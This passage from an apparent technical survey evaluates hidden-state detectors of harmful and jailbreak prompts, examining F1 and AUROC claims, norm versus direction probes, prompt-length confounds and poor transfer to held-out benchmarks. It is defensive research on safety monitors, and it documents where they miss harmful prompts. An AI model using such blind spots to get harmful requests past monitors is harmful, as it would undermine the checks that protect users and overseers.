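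A small neural network with 32 hidden units classifies the prompt from the seven numbers. Its 224 input weights, 32 biases and 32 output weights make 288 parameters, not counting the final constant. The directions for a 32-layer model take up 262 KB. Storing a full covariance matrix for each layer would take 1.07 GB, according to the conference slides for *HERALD* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026). MLPM needs about as little storage as the directions do, because its score at each layer also reduces to one vector and a constant.

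On the eight datasets used to test MLPM, Herald's average F1 is 86.3 with Llama-8B, 86.3 with Mistral-7B, 89.3 with OLMo2-7B and 84.7 with Qwen3-8B. These scores are 2.8 to 4.6 points above the better of two simpler hidden-state classifiers, and one or two points below MLPM's. The comparison with MLPM is only approximate. Mohammad and Bayazıt describe their measure as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, but that average makes little sense for HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests, which contain no harmless prompts.

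The choice of measure matters most on WildJailbreak, where they claim Herald's main advantage. They write that Herald, with every language model, beats all four guard models there, but their results show this only with OLMo2-7B, where Herald scores 98.4 against 96.9 for the best guard. With the other three language models, Herald scores 92.1 to 95.8. If these are ordinary F1 scores on the version that Chrabąszcz and colleagues used, flagging every prompt would score 95.0. Herald trails the best guard by 4.3 points on ToxicChat and 8.4 on the OpenAI set.

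The ablations measure how much each part of the method contributes. The full detector's scores in the ablations match its eight-dataset averages, so the other ablation figures are presumably averages over the same datasets.

| Version | Llama-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Herald | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
| Plain mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Random directions | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
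| Variances only, no correlations | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| No shrinkage | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Hidden states not normalised | 85.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Final layer's value only | 84.7 | 84.4 | 87.8 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Mean over tokens | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| First token | 80.6 | 79.3 | 82.4 |

Replacing the mean difference with the discriminant direction adds only 0.5 to 0.8 points. Dividing each coordinate by its variance while ignoring correlations between coordinates does slightly worse than the mean difference, so the gain depends on cancelling variation that coordinates share. MLPM gained far more from switching to Mahalanobis distance. Herald uses a trained classifier to set the final boundary whichever direction it uses, which may make up for much of what a cruder direction loses.

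The collapse without shrinkage is larger than expected in theory. The full training set contains more than 10,000 prompts, well over Llama-8B's 4,096 coordinates, so the covariance matrix should have an inverse. Rounding errors may be the cause, since a few coordinates with enormous values make a matrix hard to invert accurately. With only 100 training examples, Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage scores 79.6 and the raw inverse scores 52.1. Adding a fixed constant to the variances scores higher than both, at 81.7, even though Mohammad and Bayazıt recommend Ledoit–Wolf particularly for small samples.

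Normalising the hidden states improves this detector by 1.2 to 1.5 points, more than the choice of direction does. Mohammad and Bayazıt explain that raw projections mix a prompt's direction with its norm, which varies with the layer and the length of the prompt.

The path through the layers is the paper's main idea, but the final value alone comes within two points of the full detector, and the best single layer comes closer. Mohammad and Bayazıt say the onset layer contributes most, but their figures for it are inconsistent. Adding it last raises Llama-8B's score from 86.1 to 86.3, while removing it from the full set lowers the score to 85.4. The two scores without it, 86.1 and 85.4, should be almost identical.

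Mohammad and Bayazıt's explanation of the path is also doubtful. They argue that a jailbreak hides its intent in the early tokens and reveals it gradually, which produces a rising path. But the path runs through layers, not tokens, and attention gives the last token access to the whole prompt from the first layer on. Jailbreaks also have the earliest onset, at around layer 7, compared with layer 19 for social stereotypes. Mohammad and Bayazıt associate the first eight or so layers with surface form, so this early onset could reflect the recognisable style of jailbreaks.

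The first-token result is further evidence for this. With a BOS token or a chat template, the first token's state would be identical for every prompt. If the scores of 79 to 82 are right, the prompts probably had neither, and their opening words alone separate the classes fairly well.

In one test, Mohammad and Bayazıt lengthened jailbreak prompts by appending harmless tokens. Llama-8B's score on WildGuardMix fell from 86.3 to 85.0 with 50 extra tokens and to 81.5 with 200. If Herald simply scored longer prompts as more harmful, the padding would have made these prompts easier to detect.

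They also report that directions fitted to different random splits of the data have cosine similarities above 0.97, which rules out sampling noise as the main source of the direction. The direction could still reflect prompt length rather than harm, because a difference in length between the classes would appear in every split.

### A difference in length between the classes

Discriminant analysis discounts length if it varies within each class. It doesn't remove a difference in average length between the classes. Suppose harmful prompts average 1 unit higher than safe ones in harm and 1 unit higher in length, the two vary independently, and harm has a variance of 1. If length has a variance of 9, the weights are

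$$w_{\text{harm}}=\frac{1}{1}=1,\qquad w_{\text{length}}=\frac{1}{9}.$$

If the variance of length is 0.25, the weight on length is $1/0.25=4$, four times the weight on harm. The direction then points mostly along length, although it was meant to discount it.

The problem would not show in the AUROC. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $s$, the AUROC is $\Phi(g/(s\sqrt2))$, where $g$ is the gap between the average scores and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column of the table shows the results of applying the same weights to new prompts whose length has the same average in both classes and a variance of 9.

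| Variance of length in the reference set | Direction | Weight on length | AUROC, similar prompts | AUROC, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | discriminant | 1/9 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 9 | mean difference | 1 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | discriminant | 4 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | mean difference | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

A direction that captured only harm would score 0.76 in every case. When prompt lengths vary widely in the reference set, the discriminant direction scores close to this on both kinds of prompts. When the reference prompts have uniform lengths, it scores 0.94 on similar prompts but is almost useless on new prompts, where even the mean difference does better.

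Uniform datasets are therefore especially risky for this method. For example, final punctuation separates AdvBench from Alpaca and has almost no variance within either, so only shrinkage would keep its weight from becoming very large. WildGuardMix is a safer reference set because both of its classes contain short plain requests and long adversarial ones. The classes could still differ in average length, and the remaining weight on length would then depend on the size of that difference.

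### What a high AUROC can hide

Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 small models shows that AUROC may be a poor measure of a detector's usefulness. The direction he labels "LDA" is the plain mean difference, which equals the discriminant direction only if prompts vary equally in every direction. He compares it with two other directions and fits all three to 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts.

The second direction, Soft-AUC, starts from the mean difference and adjusts it to rank harmful prompts above safe ones. It maximises

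$$\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i,j}\sigma\!\left(w^{\top}(x_i-x_j)\right),$$

where $x_i$ runs over the $n_+$ harmful vectors, $x_j$ runs over the $n_-$ safe ones, and $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. The sum is a smoothed version of AUROC. The third method applies the same objective to the angle between a prompt's vector and the direction, which leaves out the norm.

| Method | Average AUROC | Average TPR at 1% FPR | Angle from the mean difference |
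|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-AUC projection | 0.982 | 0.797 | 9° |
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0° |
| Soft-AUC angle | 0.962 | 0.607 | 73° |

The first two methods differ by 0.007 in AUROC and by 0.091 in TPR, which is thirteen times as much. Much of this disparity arises because a small difference in AUROC near its maximum can correspond to a large difference in missed prompts. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal spread, AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982 would correspond to TPRs of about 0.67 and 0.74, a difference nearly ten times as large as the one in AUROC.

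The 73 degrees separate a direction used for projections from one used for angles, rather than a discriminant from a mean difference as the label "LDA" might suggest. Both directions detect harm well, so a high AUROC doesn't identify a unique "harm direction". In Qwen2.5, the projections fell below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while the angles stayed above 0.95. A few very large coordinates could cause this if their random variation dominated the difference of averages. An inverse covariance would discount that variation.

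TPR can fall sharply while AUROC stays fairly high. When Llorente-Saguer took the mean-difference direction from the base version of Gemma-3-1B and applied it to the instruction-tuned version, AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 17.5%. A direction fitted to the tuned model's own states worked well, so the tuned model still separated the prompts, but along a different direction.

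The choice of safe prompts also affects the true-positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false-alarm rate. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts at this threshold when the safe prompts came from Alpaca, but only 15% to 31% when they came from XSTest. A few difficult safe prompts can therefore lower the TPR sharply even when average performance is good. TPR estimates at this threshold are also imprecise. For the mean difference on one Qwen2.5 model, the 95% interval is 0.33 to 0.62 for TPR, compared with 0.952 to 0.969 for AUROC.

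### Geometry-Lite

*Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) examines low false-alarm rates on broader data, using seven safety benchmarks and nine instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Geometry-Lite takes the last-token state of the templated prompt at every layer and scores it in three ways. The first score is the difference between the state's Euclidean distances to the safe and unsafe centroids. The second compares its average cosine distances to its eight nearest safe and eight nearest unsafe neighbours. The third is the output of a logistic regression. Geometry-Lite then reduces each method's scores across the layers to 13 numbers and feeds the resulting 39 to a final logistic regression.

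| Test prompts | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 3% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven benchmarks | 0.955 | 0.409 | 0.643 | 0.750 |
| Three hard benchmarks | 0.883 | 0.206 | 0.380 | 0.484 |
| The same three, each held out of training | 0.821 | 0.097 | 0.203 | 0.291 |

The detector misses 59% of unsafe prompts when it may flag only 1% of safe ones, despite an AUROC of 0.955. The three hard benchmarks are BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain real users' queries and other data labelled by people. When Sim and Park left one of these out of training and tested on it, the detector caught fewer than one unsafe prompt in ten at the same 1% limit. The figures at 1% are noisy, since the full test set has only about 870 prompts and the hard subset about 400, but performance at 3% and 5% is also poor.

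Using several layers improves detection at low false-alarm rates more than it improves AUROC. Compared with the best single-layer probe, Geometry-Lite raises AUROC on the full test by 0.014 and TPR at 3% FPR by 0.079. But at 1% FPR on the hard benchmarks, its TPR is barely higher, at 0.206 against 0.200.

The improvement comes mostly from how far a prompt is on the unsafe side of the boundary, and for how many layers. The 21 numbers that describe this position reach an AUROC of 0.954 on their own, while the six that describe movement between layers reach 0.900. Adding the movement and shape of the path to the position corrected 108 errors and introduced 62 across 23,481 predictions. This casts doubt on Herald's emphasis on the shape of the path, though the comparison is inexact because Sim and Park count the total rise as part of position, while Herald counts it as part of the path's shape.

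Their other main finding is that fitted boundaries beat simple averages on familiar benchmarks but, on average, do no better on benchmarks left out of training. A detector that combines logistic-regression scores from every layer has an AUROC of 0.954 on familiar benchmarks, compared with 0.911 for one that combines projections onto the mean difference. Both average 0.889 on the left-out benchmarks, but they differ widely on individual ones. The mean difference is well ahead on ToxicChat (0.877 to 0.799), and logistic regression is ahead on WildJailbreak (0.965 to 0.920).

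Sim and Park also measured the gap between the classes relative to the spread within them. For the hard benchmarks, the gap with logistic regression falls from 2.80 on the training data to 0.85 on the held-out benchmark. With distances to the centroids, it falls only from 1.05 to 0.96. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the centroid scores alone catch 37.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 29.1% for the full Geometry-Lite.

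In the length example, a direction fitted to a uniform reference set also performs better on familiar prompts, but its performance drops more on new ones. Sim and Park tested logistic regression, not discriminant analysis, and didn't match prompts for length, so their results don't show which differences between the datasets the fitted boundary relied on. In Herald's ablation, the discriminant direction does slightly better than the mean difference, and seven of the eight test sets come from outside the training data, so discounting variation within each class doesn't always transfer badly. A varied reference set such as WildGuardMix may explain the difference.

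## Whether the norm alone separates harmful from harmless prompts

Herald discards the norm of each hidden state, while MLPM, FreqMask-KM and Geometry-Lite let it affect their scores. Whether it is worth keeping depends on how much it has to do with harm. Any hidden state other than zero is the product of a norm and a direction,

$$h = r\,u, \qquad r=\lVert h\rVert, \qquad u=\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert},$$

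so one can train three probes on the same labelled prompts, one on $h$, one on $u$ and one on $r$.

The norm is informative by itself if a norm-only probe beats chance, and it adds something to the direction if the full probe beats the direction-only probe. The norm can be informative and still add nothing, because the direction may contain the same information. For example, if every hidden state had the form (3, $x$) with $x$ positive, the direction would determine $x$ and therefore the norm. So a direction-only probe can still pick up whatever made the norms differ, including prompt length.

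### Truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity

Aparin and Gaintseva ran this test with linear probes on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets were TruthfulQA (true and false answers to questions), SST-2 and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews), and CivilComments (toxic and non-toxic online comments). They computed their steering directions, described below, from the last-token state of the prompt, and the probes presumably use the same state. The table shows their accuracy averaged over the seven models.

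| Dataset | Full state | Direction only | Norm only | Range of norm-only scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% | 50.5–57.9% |
| SST-2 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% | 45.2–53.4% |
| CivilComments | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% | 46.6–56.8% |
| IMDB | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% | 47.9–55.1% |

Removing the norm changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes did little better than guessing. If a test had 250 examples, half from each class, a guessing probe would score between 44% and 56% about 95% of the time, and nearly all the norm-only scores lie in that range. TruthfulQA may be an exception, since the norm-only probes scored above 50% on it for all seven models. But the seven results aren't independent, because they come from the same dataset, and a slight difference in wording between true and false answers could explain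 them all.

Gemma-2-9B's last-token norms vary widely on CivilComments, with a standard deviation equal to 82% of their mean, compared with 7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Yet its norm-only probe scored 46.6% on that dataset, so a norm can vary a lot without tracking the label. However, the full probe was also weak on Gemma, scoring 66% on CivilComments and 58% on TruthfulQA, so the probes on this model had less signal to find.

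A linear probe on a single number can only set one threshold, so it would miss some differences between classes. Suppose two classes have the same average norm of 100, with standard deviations of 2 and 10. The best single threshold classifies 66% of examples correctly, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A rule with two thresholds, which assigns everything between about 96 and 104 to the narrower class, classifies 82% correctly. The near-chance results therefore rule out a strong tendency for one class to have larger norms, but they don't rule out a difference in spread.

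### How far this carries to harmful prompts

None of the four concepts is prompt harmfulness. Toxicity is the closest, but a toxic comment is abusive, whereas a harmful prompt asks for something dangerous. A polite request for a poison recipe is harmful but not toxic, and the reverse is true of an insulting question about the weather.

The toxic and non-toxic comments come from one source, as do the positive and negative reviews within each review dataset. Harm benchmarks, by contrast, often take harmful prompts from one collection and safe ones from another, and the two collections differ in punctuation, sentence form and length. So the results make it less likely that the norm of the last-token state tracks offensive content, but a norm-only probe could still do very well on AdvBench and Alpaca.

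Some evidence comes from harmful prompts, but it is indirect. On Llorente-Saguer's 12 small models, the angle-based score, which ignores the norm, caught fewer harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate than the best projection, which keeps it. The norm could explain this gap, but so could the very different directions the two scores use, or prompt length, because max pooling tends to give longer prompts larger norms. In Herald, which uses last-token states, normalising raised the F1 score by more than a point.

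*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) examines norms more directly, mapping the average norm of each token's hidden state at every layer for harmless prompts and for jailbreaks, as well as the difference between the two. These averages can show where in the network norms differ, but not how much individual prompts overlap, which affects how well a detector could separate them. Jailbreaks also tend to use different kinds of text, such as role-play and long instructions, so a difference in norm could come from the style of the text rather than the harmful request.

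A single number can be enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Projecting a hidden state onto the difference between the two class averages gives just one number, and that number separated Llorente-Saguer's prompts well. The comparison is therefore not necessarily unfair to the norm, even though a direction has thousands of numbers and the norm is only one.

### What the norm affects

The norm still matters to the model. Aparin and Gaintseva's main subject is steering, which changes hidden states while a model writes in order to push its output towards a concept. In one experiment, they turned each token's state until its cosine similarity with a concept direction $s$ reached a target $\gamma$, and multiplied its norm by a factor $\beta$:

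$$y=\beta r\left(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right).$$

Here $v$ is the direction of the original state's component perpendicular to $s$. The table shows the damage as a multiple of the unsteered model's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Target cosine $\gamma$ | $\beta=0.9$ | $\beta=1.0$ | $\beta=1.1$ | $\beta=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
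| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Under strong steering, increasing the norm by 20% nearly halved the perplexity, while the effect on the concept changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points across the four values of $\beta$. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a state with a fixed norm has limited room, so a strong push towards one concept crowds out other information. If a state starts at right angles to $s$, turning it to $\gamma=0.7$ shrinks its original content to 71%, and $\beta=1.2$ brings that back to 86%. The norm hardly matters under gentle steering, and the benefit is large only where steering has already done severe damage. Even with the larger norm, perplexity there is still 84 times the normal level.

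Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared the two parts by disturbing each by the same Euclidean distance $\delta$. They either rescaled a hidden state by $1\pm\delta/r$ or rotated it by the angle

$$\theta=\arccos\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2r^2}\right).$$

A hidden state with a norm of 20 can be moved a distance of 5 by scaling it by 0.75 or 1.25, or by rotating it about 14 degrees. In Pythia-410M, rotating states by a distance of 1 raised the next-word prediction loss by 0.368, while rescaling them by the same distance raised it by only 0.009. But rescaling hurt the model's grammar more. At a distance of 5, it lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence from pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs" from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation lowered it to 87.9%.

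This probably happens because each layer normalises its input but adds its output to the unnormalised state. Making that state 25% larger gives the layer's output less weight in the sum, even if the output itself is unchanged.

Vardhan and Teja also trained the three probes to identify a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The full state gave 82.3% accuracy, the direction 81.6% and the norm 29.7%, where chance was 16.7%, so the norm contains some information about part of speech. It also correlates with how deeply the word is nested in the sentence's grammar, but only weakly (0.142), which accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. These results may not carry over to other architectures. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which normalises its layers' inputs differently, small changes of norm harmed prediction about five times as much as small rotations.

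Changing a hidden state's norm can disrupt a model's output even if harmful and harmless prompts have the same norms. The probes are therefore more relevant to detection than the steering and rescaling experiments.

### Languages and capital letters

An informal experiment classified text by the sizes of the numbers in its hidden states, ignoring which coordinate each number came from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 200 sentences for each combination of ten subjects and twelve styles or languages. For each combination and layer, the classifier estimated how often values of each size occur, then assigned a new sentence to the combination that made its values most likely. A second version used only extreme values, those in small clusters away from the bulk of the distribution.

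Japanese sentences were easy to recognise in all six models, which were small versions of Pythia and GPT-2. Spanish and all-caps text were moderately easy, and all-lowercase text was easier than most of the remaining styles. Subjects were harder, with many F1 scores between 0.2 and 0.35. The highest subject scores were for effective altruism and American football, partly because the classifier assigned too many sentences to them. Using only the extreme values raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for styles in four models, but failed almost completely in the two smallest Pythia models.

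The categories that stood out describe a prompt's form, and a prompt in Japanese or in capitals can ask for either a cake recipe or a bomb recipe. The subject scores suggest that the values also contain some information about meaning, but much less.

This isn't quite a test of the norm, because the classifier could succeed where the norm fails. The norm also ignores which coordinate each value came from, but it reduces all the values to one number, the square root of the sum of their squares. Prompt length may also affect the result, since tokenizers built mainly from English text tend to split Japanese and capitalised words into more tokens, and the experimenter describes no control for token count.

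### When form and harm go together

These results are compatible. The norm can contain information about a prompt's form and almost none about its content, and still predict harm in a dataset where harmful prompts have a distinctive form. Suppose the norm depends only on whether a prompt has some feature, such as a final full stop. Let $A$ be the AUROC with which the norm separates prompts with the feature from prompts without it, and let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of harmful and safe prompts that have it. The AUROC for harm is then

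$$\frac12+(p-q)\left(A-\frac12\right).$$

With $A=0.9$, the score depends entirely on how the dataset was put together.

| Harmful prompts with the feature | Safe prompts with the feature | AUROC for harm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.18 |

Real benchmarks can be more extreme than the first row. In a model where full stops have unusually large norms, a norm score on raw prompts could separate AdvBench from Alpaca almost perfectly by their final punctuation. The same score would then miss nearly all of HarmBench, whose prompts are just as harmful but, according to Llorente-Saguer's counts, have no final punctuation. Prompt length could similarly explain the norm gap in the Pythia-1.4B experiment.

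Testing a score on two collections of harmless prompts can show whether it detects where a prompt came from instead of harm. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran this test on two hidden-state probes. The probe on an early layer separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated the two harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.866, so it mostly detected where a prompt came from. The probe on a middle layer reached 0.933 on harm, but it still separated the harmless collections with an AUROC of 0.792. These probes used more than the norm, but the same test would work for a norm-only score.

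Only prompts matched in source, format and token count can show whether the norm itself reflects harm. XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe questions are a reasonable starting point. With that many prompts, a score unrelated to harm would have an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55 in 95% of tests, so chance would rarely produce a norm-only AUROC of 0.65. The prompts should be in a chat template, because otherwise the last-token norm partly reflects the word that ends the question. The difference in norm between harmful and harmless prompts should also have the same sign on other harmful-prompt datasets in the same model. A sign that flips between AdvBench and HarmBench would suggest that the difference comes from the prompts' form.

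To be useful in a detector, the norm must also improve on the direction alone. If a probe on the full hidden state catches no more harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate than a probe on its direction, keeping the norm only makes the score vary for irrelevant reasons.

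## Tests that hold length and wording fixed

A modest difference in length can make a worthless detector look good. Suppose harmful prompts average 12 tokens and safe ones 20, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 5. A score that simply rises as prompts get shorter then has an AUROC of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{20-12}{5\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi(1.13)=0.87 .$$

Among prompts of equal length, the same score has an AUROC of 0.5. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag prompts shorter than about eight tokens and catch 23% of harmful prompts. Geometry-Lite did about as well on its three hard benchmarks. A length difference of this size would be enough to produce similar figures, though there is no evidence that Geometry-Lite got its results by measuring length.

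### Controls and what they miss

The easiest check is a length-only baseline, which scores each prompt by its token count so that the resulting AUROC can be compared with the detector's. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) includes one for a different task, detecting whether someone fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests. The average length of the training answers separated clean models from those trained with 5% harmful examples with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.70. The study's score reached at least 0.98, so length alone can't account for that result.

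A high token-count baseline shows that length could explain a detector's result, but not that the detector uses length. A baseline near 0.5 does not rule out length either. If half the harmful prompts are much shorter than the safe ones and half are much longer, token count ranks them no better than chance, but a detector that measures distance from the centroid of the safe prompts could still flag both groups for their length. A small classifier trained on token count would reveal this, because it can learn to flag both very short and very long prompts.

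In a matched-pair test, each harmful prompt has a harmless partner with the same number of tokens, so a detector can't use token count to tell them apart. The partners can still differ in wording, punctuation or source, so the best pairs also share most of their words. When the pairs come from existing prompts, any prompt without a partner is discarded. In the example, few harmless prompts are as short as five tokens, so the test would exclude most of the shortest harmful prompts.

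Another option is to sort prompts into length bands and score the detector within each band. This keeps more of the data but leaves some difference in length between harmful and safe prompts. In a band from 11 to 20 tokens, length alone would still have an AUROC of about 0.73 in the example, because the harmful prompts are mostly near the lower end and the safe ones near the upper end. Bands two tokens wide would lower that to about 0.55, but each would contain few prompts.

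Regressing length out means fitting a line that predicts the score $s$ from the length $L$, then keeping only what the line fails to predict. The slope of the line is

$$b=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s,L)}{\operatorname{Var}(L)} .$$

Fitting a line that predicts the score from prompt length, then subtracting it, can remove real signal. Suppose a score depends on harm but not on length. Harmful prompts average 2 points higher than safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the harmful prompts are also 8 tokens shorter on average, the score correlates with length across the whole test set. With equal numbers of harmful and safe prompts, the covariance is −4 and the variance of length is 41 (25 within the classes and 16 between them), which gives a slope of about −0.098 per token. Subtracting the line shrinks the gap between the class averages from 2 to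 1.22 and adds some noise from length, which lowers the AUROC to 0.78.

The remedy is to estimate the slope within the classes, so that the difference between their averages doesn't affect it. The table compares the two kinds of regression on three invented scores. The third is the harm score minus 0.2 per token.

| Score | Raw AUROC | AUROC at equal length | After regression on all prompts | After regression within classes |
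|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harm only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Harm and length | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Regressing out length within each class assumes that length has a linear effect. The norm of a mean-pooled state changes with $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so the regression should use $1/T$ for a detector that depends on that norm. If the more dangerous requests in the harmful class are longer because they give more detail, the regression also removes information about how dangerous they are.

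*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret the result of controlling for length. Its score adds up one term per token of a model's answer, so it grows with the answer's length. For single answers, regressing out length changed the AUROC by at most 0.01 in all comparisons but one. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.81 when the task was to distinguish answers by a model instructed to love owls from answers by a model without that instruction. The drop may have been the removal of a length artefact, or the regression may have removed real signal because one kind of answer was longer.

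Padding or shortening a prompt without changing its request tests the effect of length directly. *Rift* (2026) uses padding to compare honest prompts with role-play prompts that tell a small Qwen model to lie about 20 geographical facts. Its score measures how many directions a prompt's hidden states spread over. This depends on the number of tokens, and the lie prompts were longer. Prepending repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched raised their average score from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lie prompts. Padding closed about a quarter of the gap, and the lie prompt still scored higher for every fact.

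The paper attributes the rest of the gap to deception, but role-play could also cause it, and padding doesn't control for that. A long run of "Note:" is also unusual text, so it may change the hidden states for reasons other than length. Shortening prompts avoids the filler but may cut the detail that made a request harmful. Researchers should apply either method to both harmful and harmless prompts. Mohammad and Bayazıt padded only jailbreaks when they tested Herald, so their test shows whether lengthened jailbreaks escape detection but not whether long harmless prompts raise false alarms.

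### Intrinsic dimension in length bands

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) report harmful-prompt detection results by length in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*. They measure distances between the tokens of a single prompt instead of between prompts. They treat the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at one layer as a cloud of points and estimate the cloud's intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which it locally extends.

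Their main estimator, GRIDE, compares each token's distances to its second-nearest and fourth-nearest neighbours. In $D$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^D$, so the fourth neighbour is about $2^{1/D}$ times as far away as the second. This ratio is 2 on a line and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. Doubling the size of every hidden state doesn't change the ratio, so the estimate doesn't depend on overall magnitude, but it still depends on token count because a short prompt provides few points to estimate from. Viswanathan and colleagues consider the estimates reliable from about 500 tokens.

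The detector is a logistic regression on the estimates from every layer of Llama 3 8B. For comparison, a second detector uses the model's average uncertainty about the next token at each layer, measured as entropy. Viswanathan and colleagues tested both on three datasets they call MALICIOUS, JAILBREAK and ATTACK. The first two contain both harmful and harmless prompts. ATTACK's source contains only jailbreaks, so they added harmless text from the Pile, a large collection of text from web pages, books, code and other sources. The main test used 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. The table gives the accuracy for that test and for narrower length ranges.

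| Dataset | Features | 500–1,000 (main test) | 100–200 | 200–300 | 300–400 | 400–500 | 500–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALICIOUS | dimension | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| MALICIOUS | entropy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| JAILBREAK | dimension | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | – |
| JAILBREAK | entropy | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.98 | – |
| ATTACK | dimension | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
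| ATTACK | entropy | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

On MALICIOUS and ATTACK, the dimension features reach an accuracy of 0.97 on prompts of 500 to 600 tokens, higher than in the main test. If they mainly tracked length, narrowing the range of lengths should have lowered their accuracy. This is fairly good evidence against a length effect, but the paper doesn't give the share of harmful prompts in each length band. If 90% of the prompts in a band belonged to one class, a detector that always guessed that class would be 90% accurate.

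ATTACK's steady scores of 0.88 to 0.89 in the shorter bands are less informative than they look, because its harmful and harmless texts come from different sources. Almost any feature could distinguish a jailbreak from a passage of the Pile. Length also varies within these bands, and one prompt in the 100-to-200-token band can be almost twice as long as another.

On JAILBREAK, the dimension features score 0.92 in the main test but only 0.59 to 0.68 in the length bands, while entropy scores 0.65 in the main test and 0.88 to 0.98 in the bands. The two main-test figures may be in the wrong columns, since swapping them would make the results consistent. A length difference within the main test could also raise the dimension score, but it wouldn't explain why entropy scores lower there. If the figures are in the wrong columns, intrinsic dimension barely works on JAILBREAK at any length.

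In the study's other experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues cut every text to its first 1,024 tokens so that length couldn't bias the estimates. Cutting the prompts in the detection test to the same length would have been a stronger control than length bands, but it might have removed harmful requests that came late in a prompt.

### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested whether hidden-state probes respond to a prompt's harmfulness or to its wording. They used seven instruction-tuned models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters: two from Gemma 3, two from Llama 3.1 and three from Qwen2.5. Their probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. Its input was the final layer's hidden state at the last token.

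The harmful prompts came from seven datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones came from the instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly and two sets of factual questions. Probes trained and tested on prompts from the same pair of datasets were more than 98% accurate. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset and tested them on other datasets. The table shows the share of prompts flagged as harmful by probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval.

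| Model | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4% | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

With a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions in place of BeaverTailsEval, the probes caught at most 7.5% of HarmBench and 15.2% of AdvBench.

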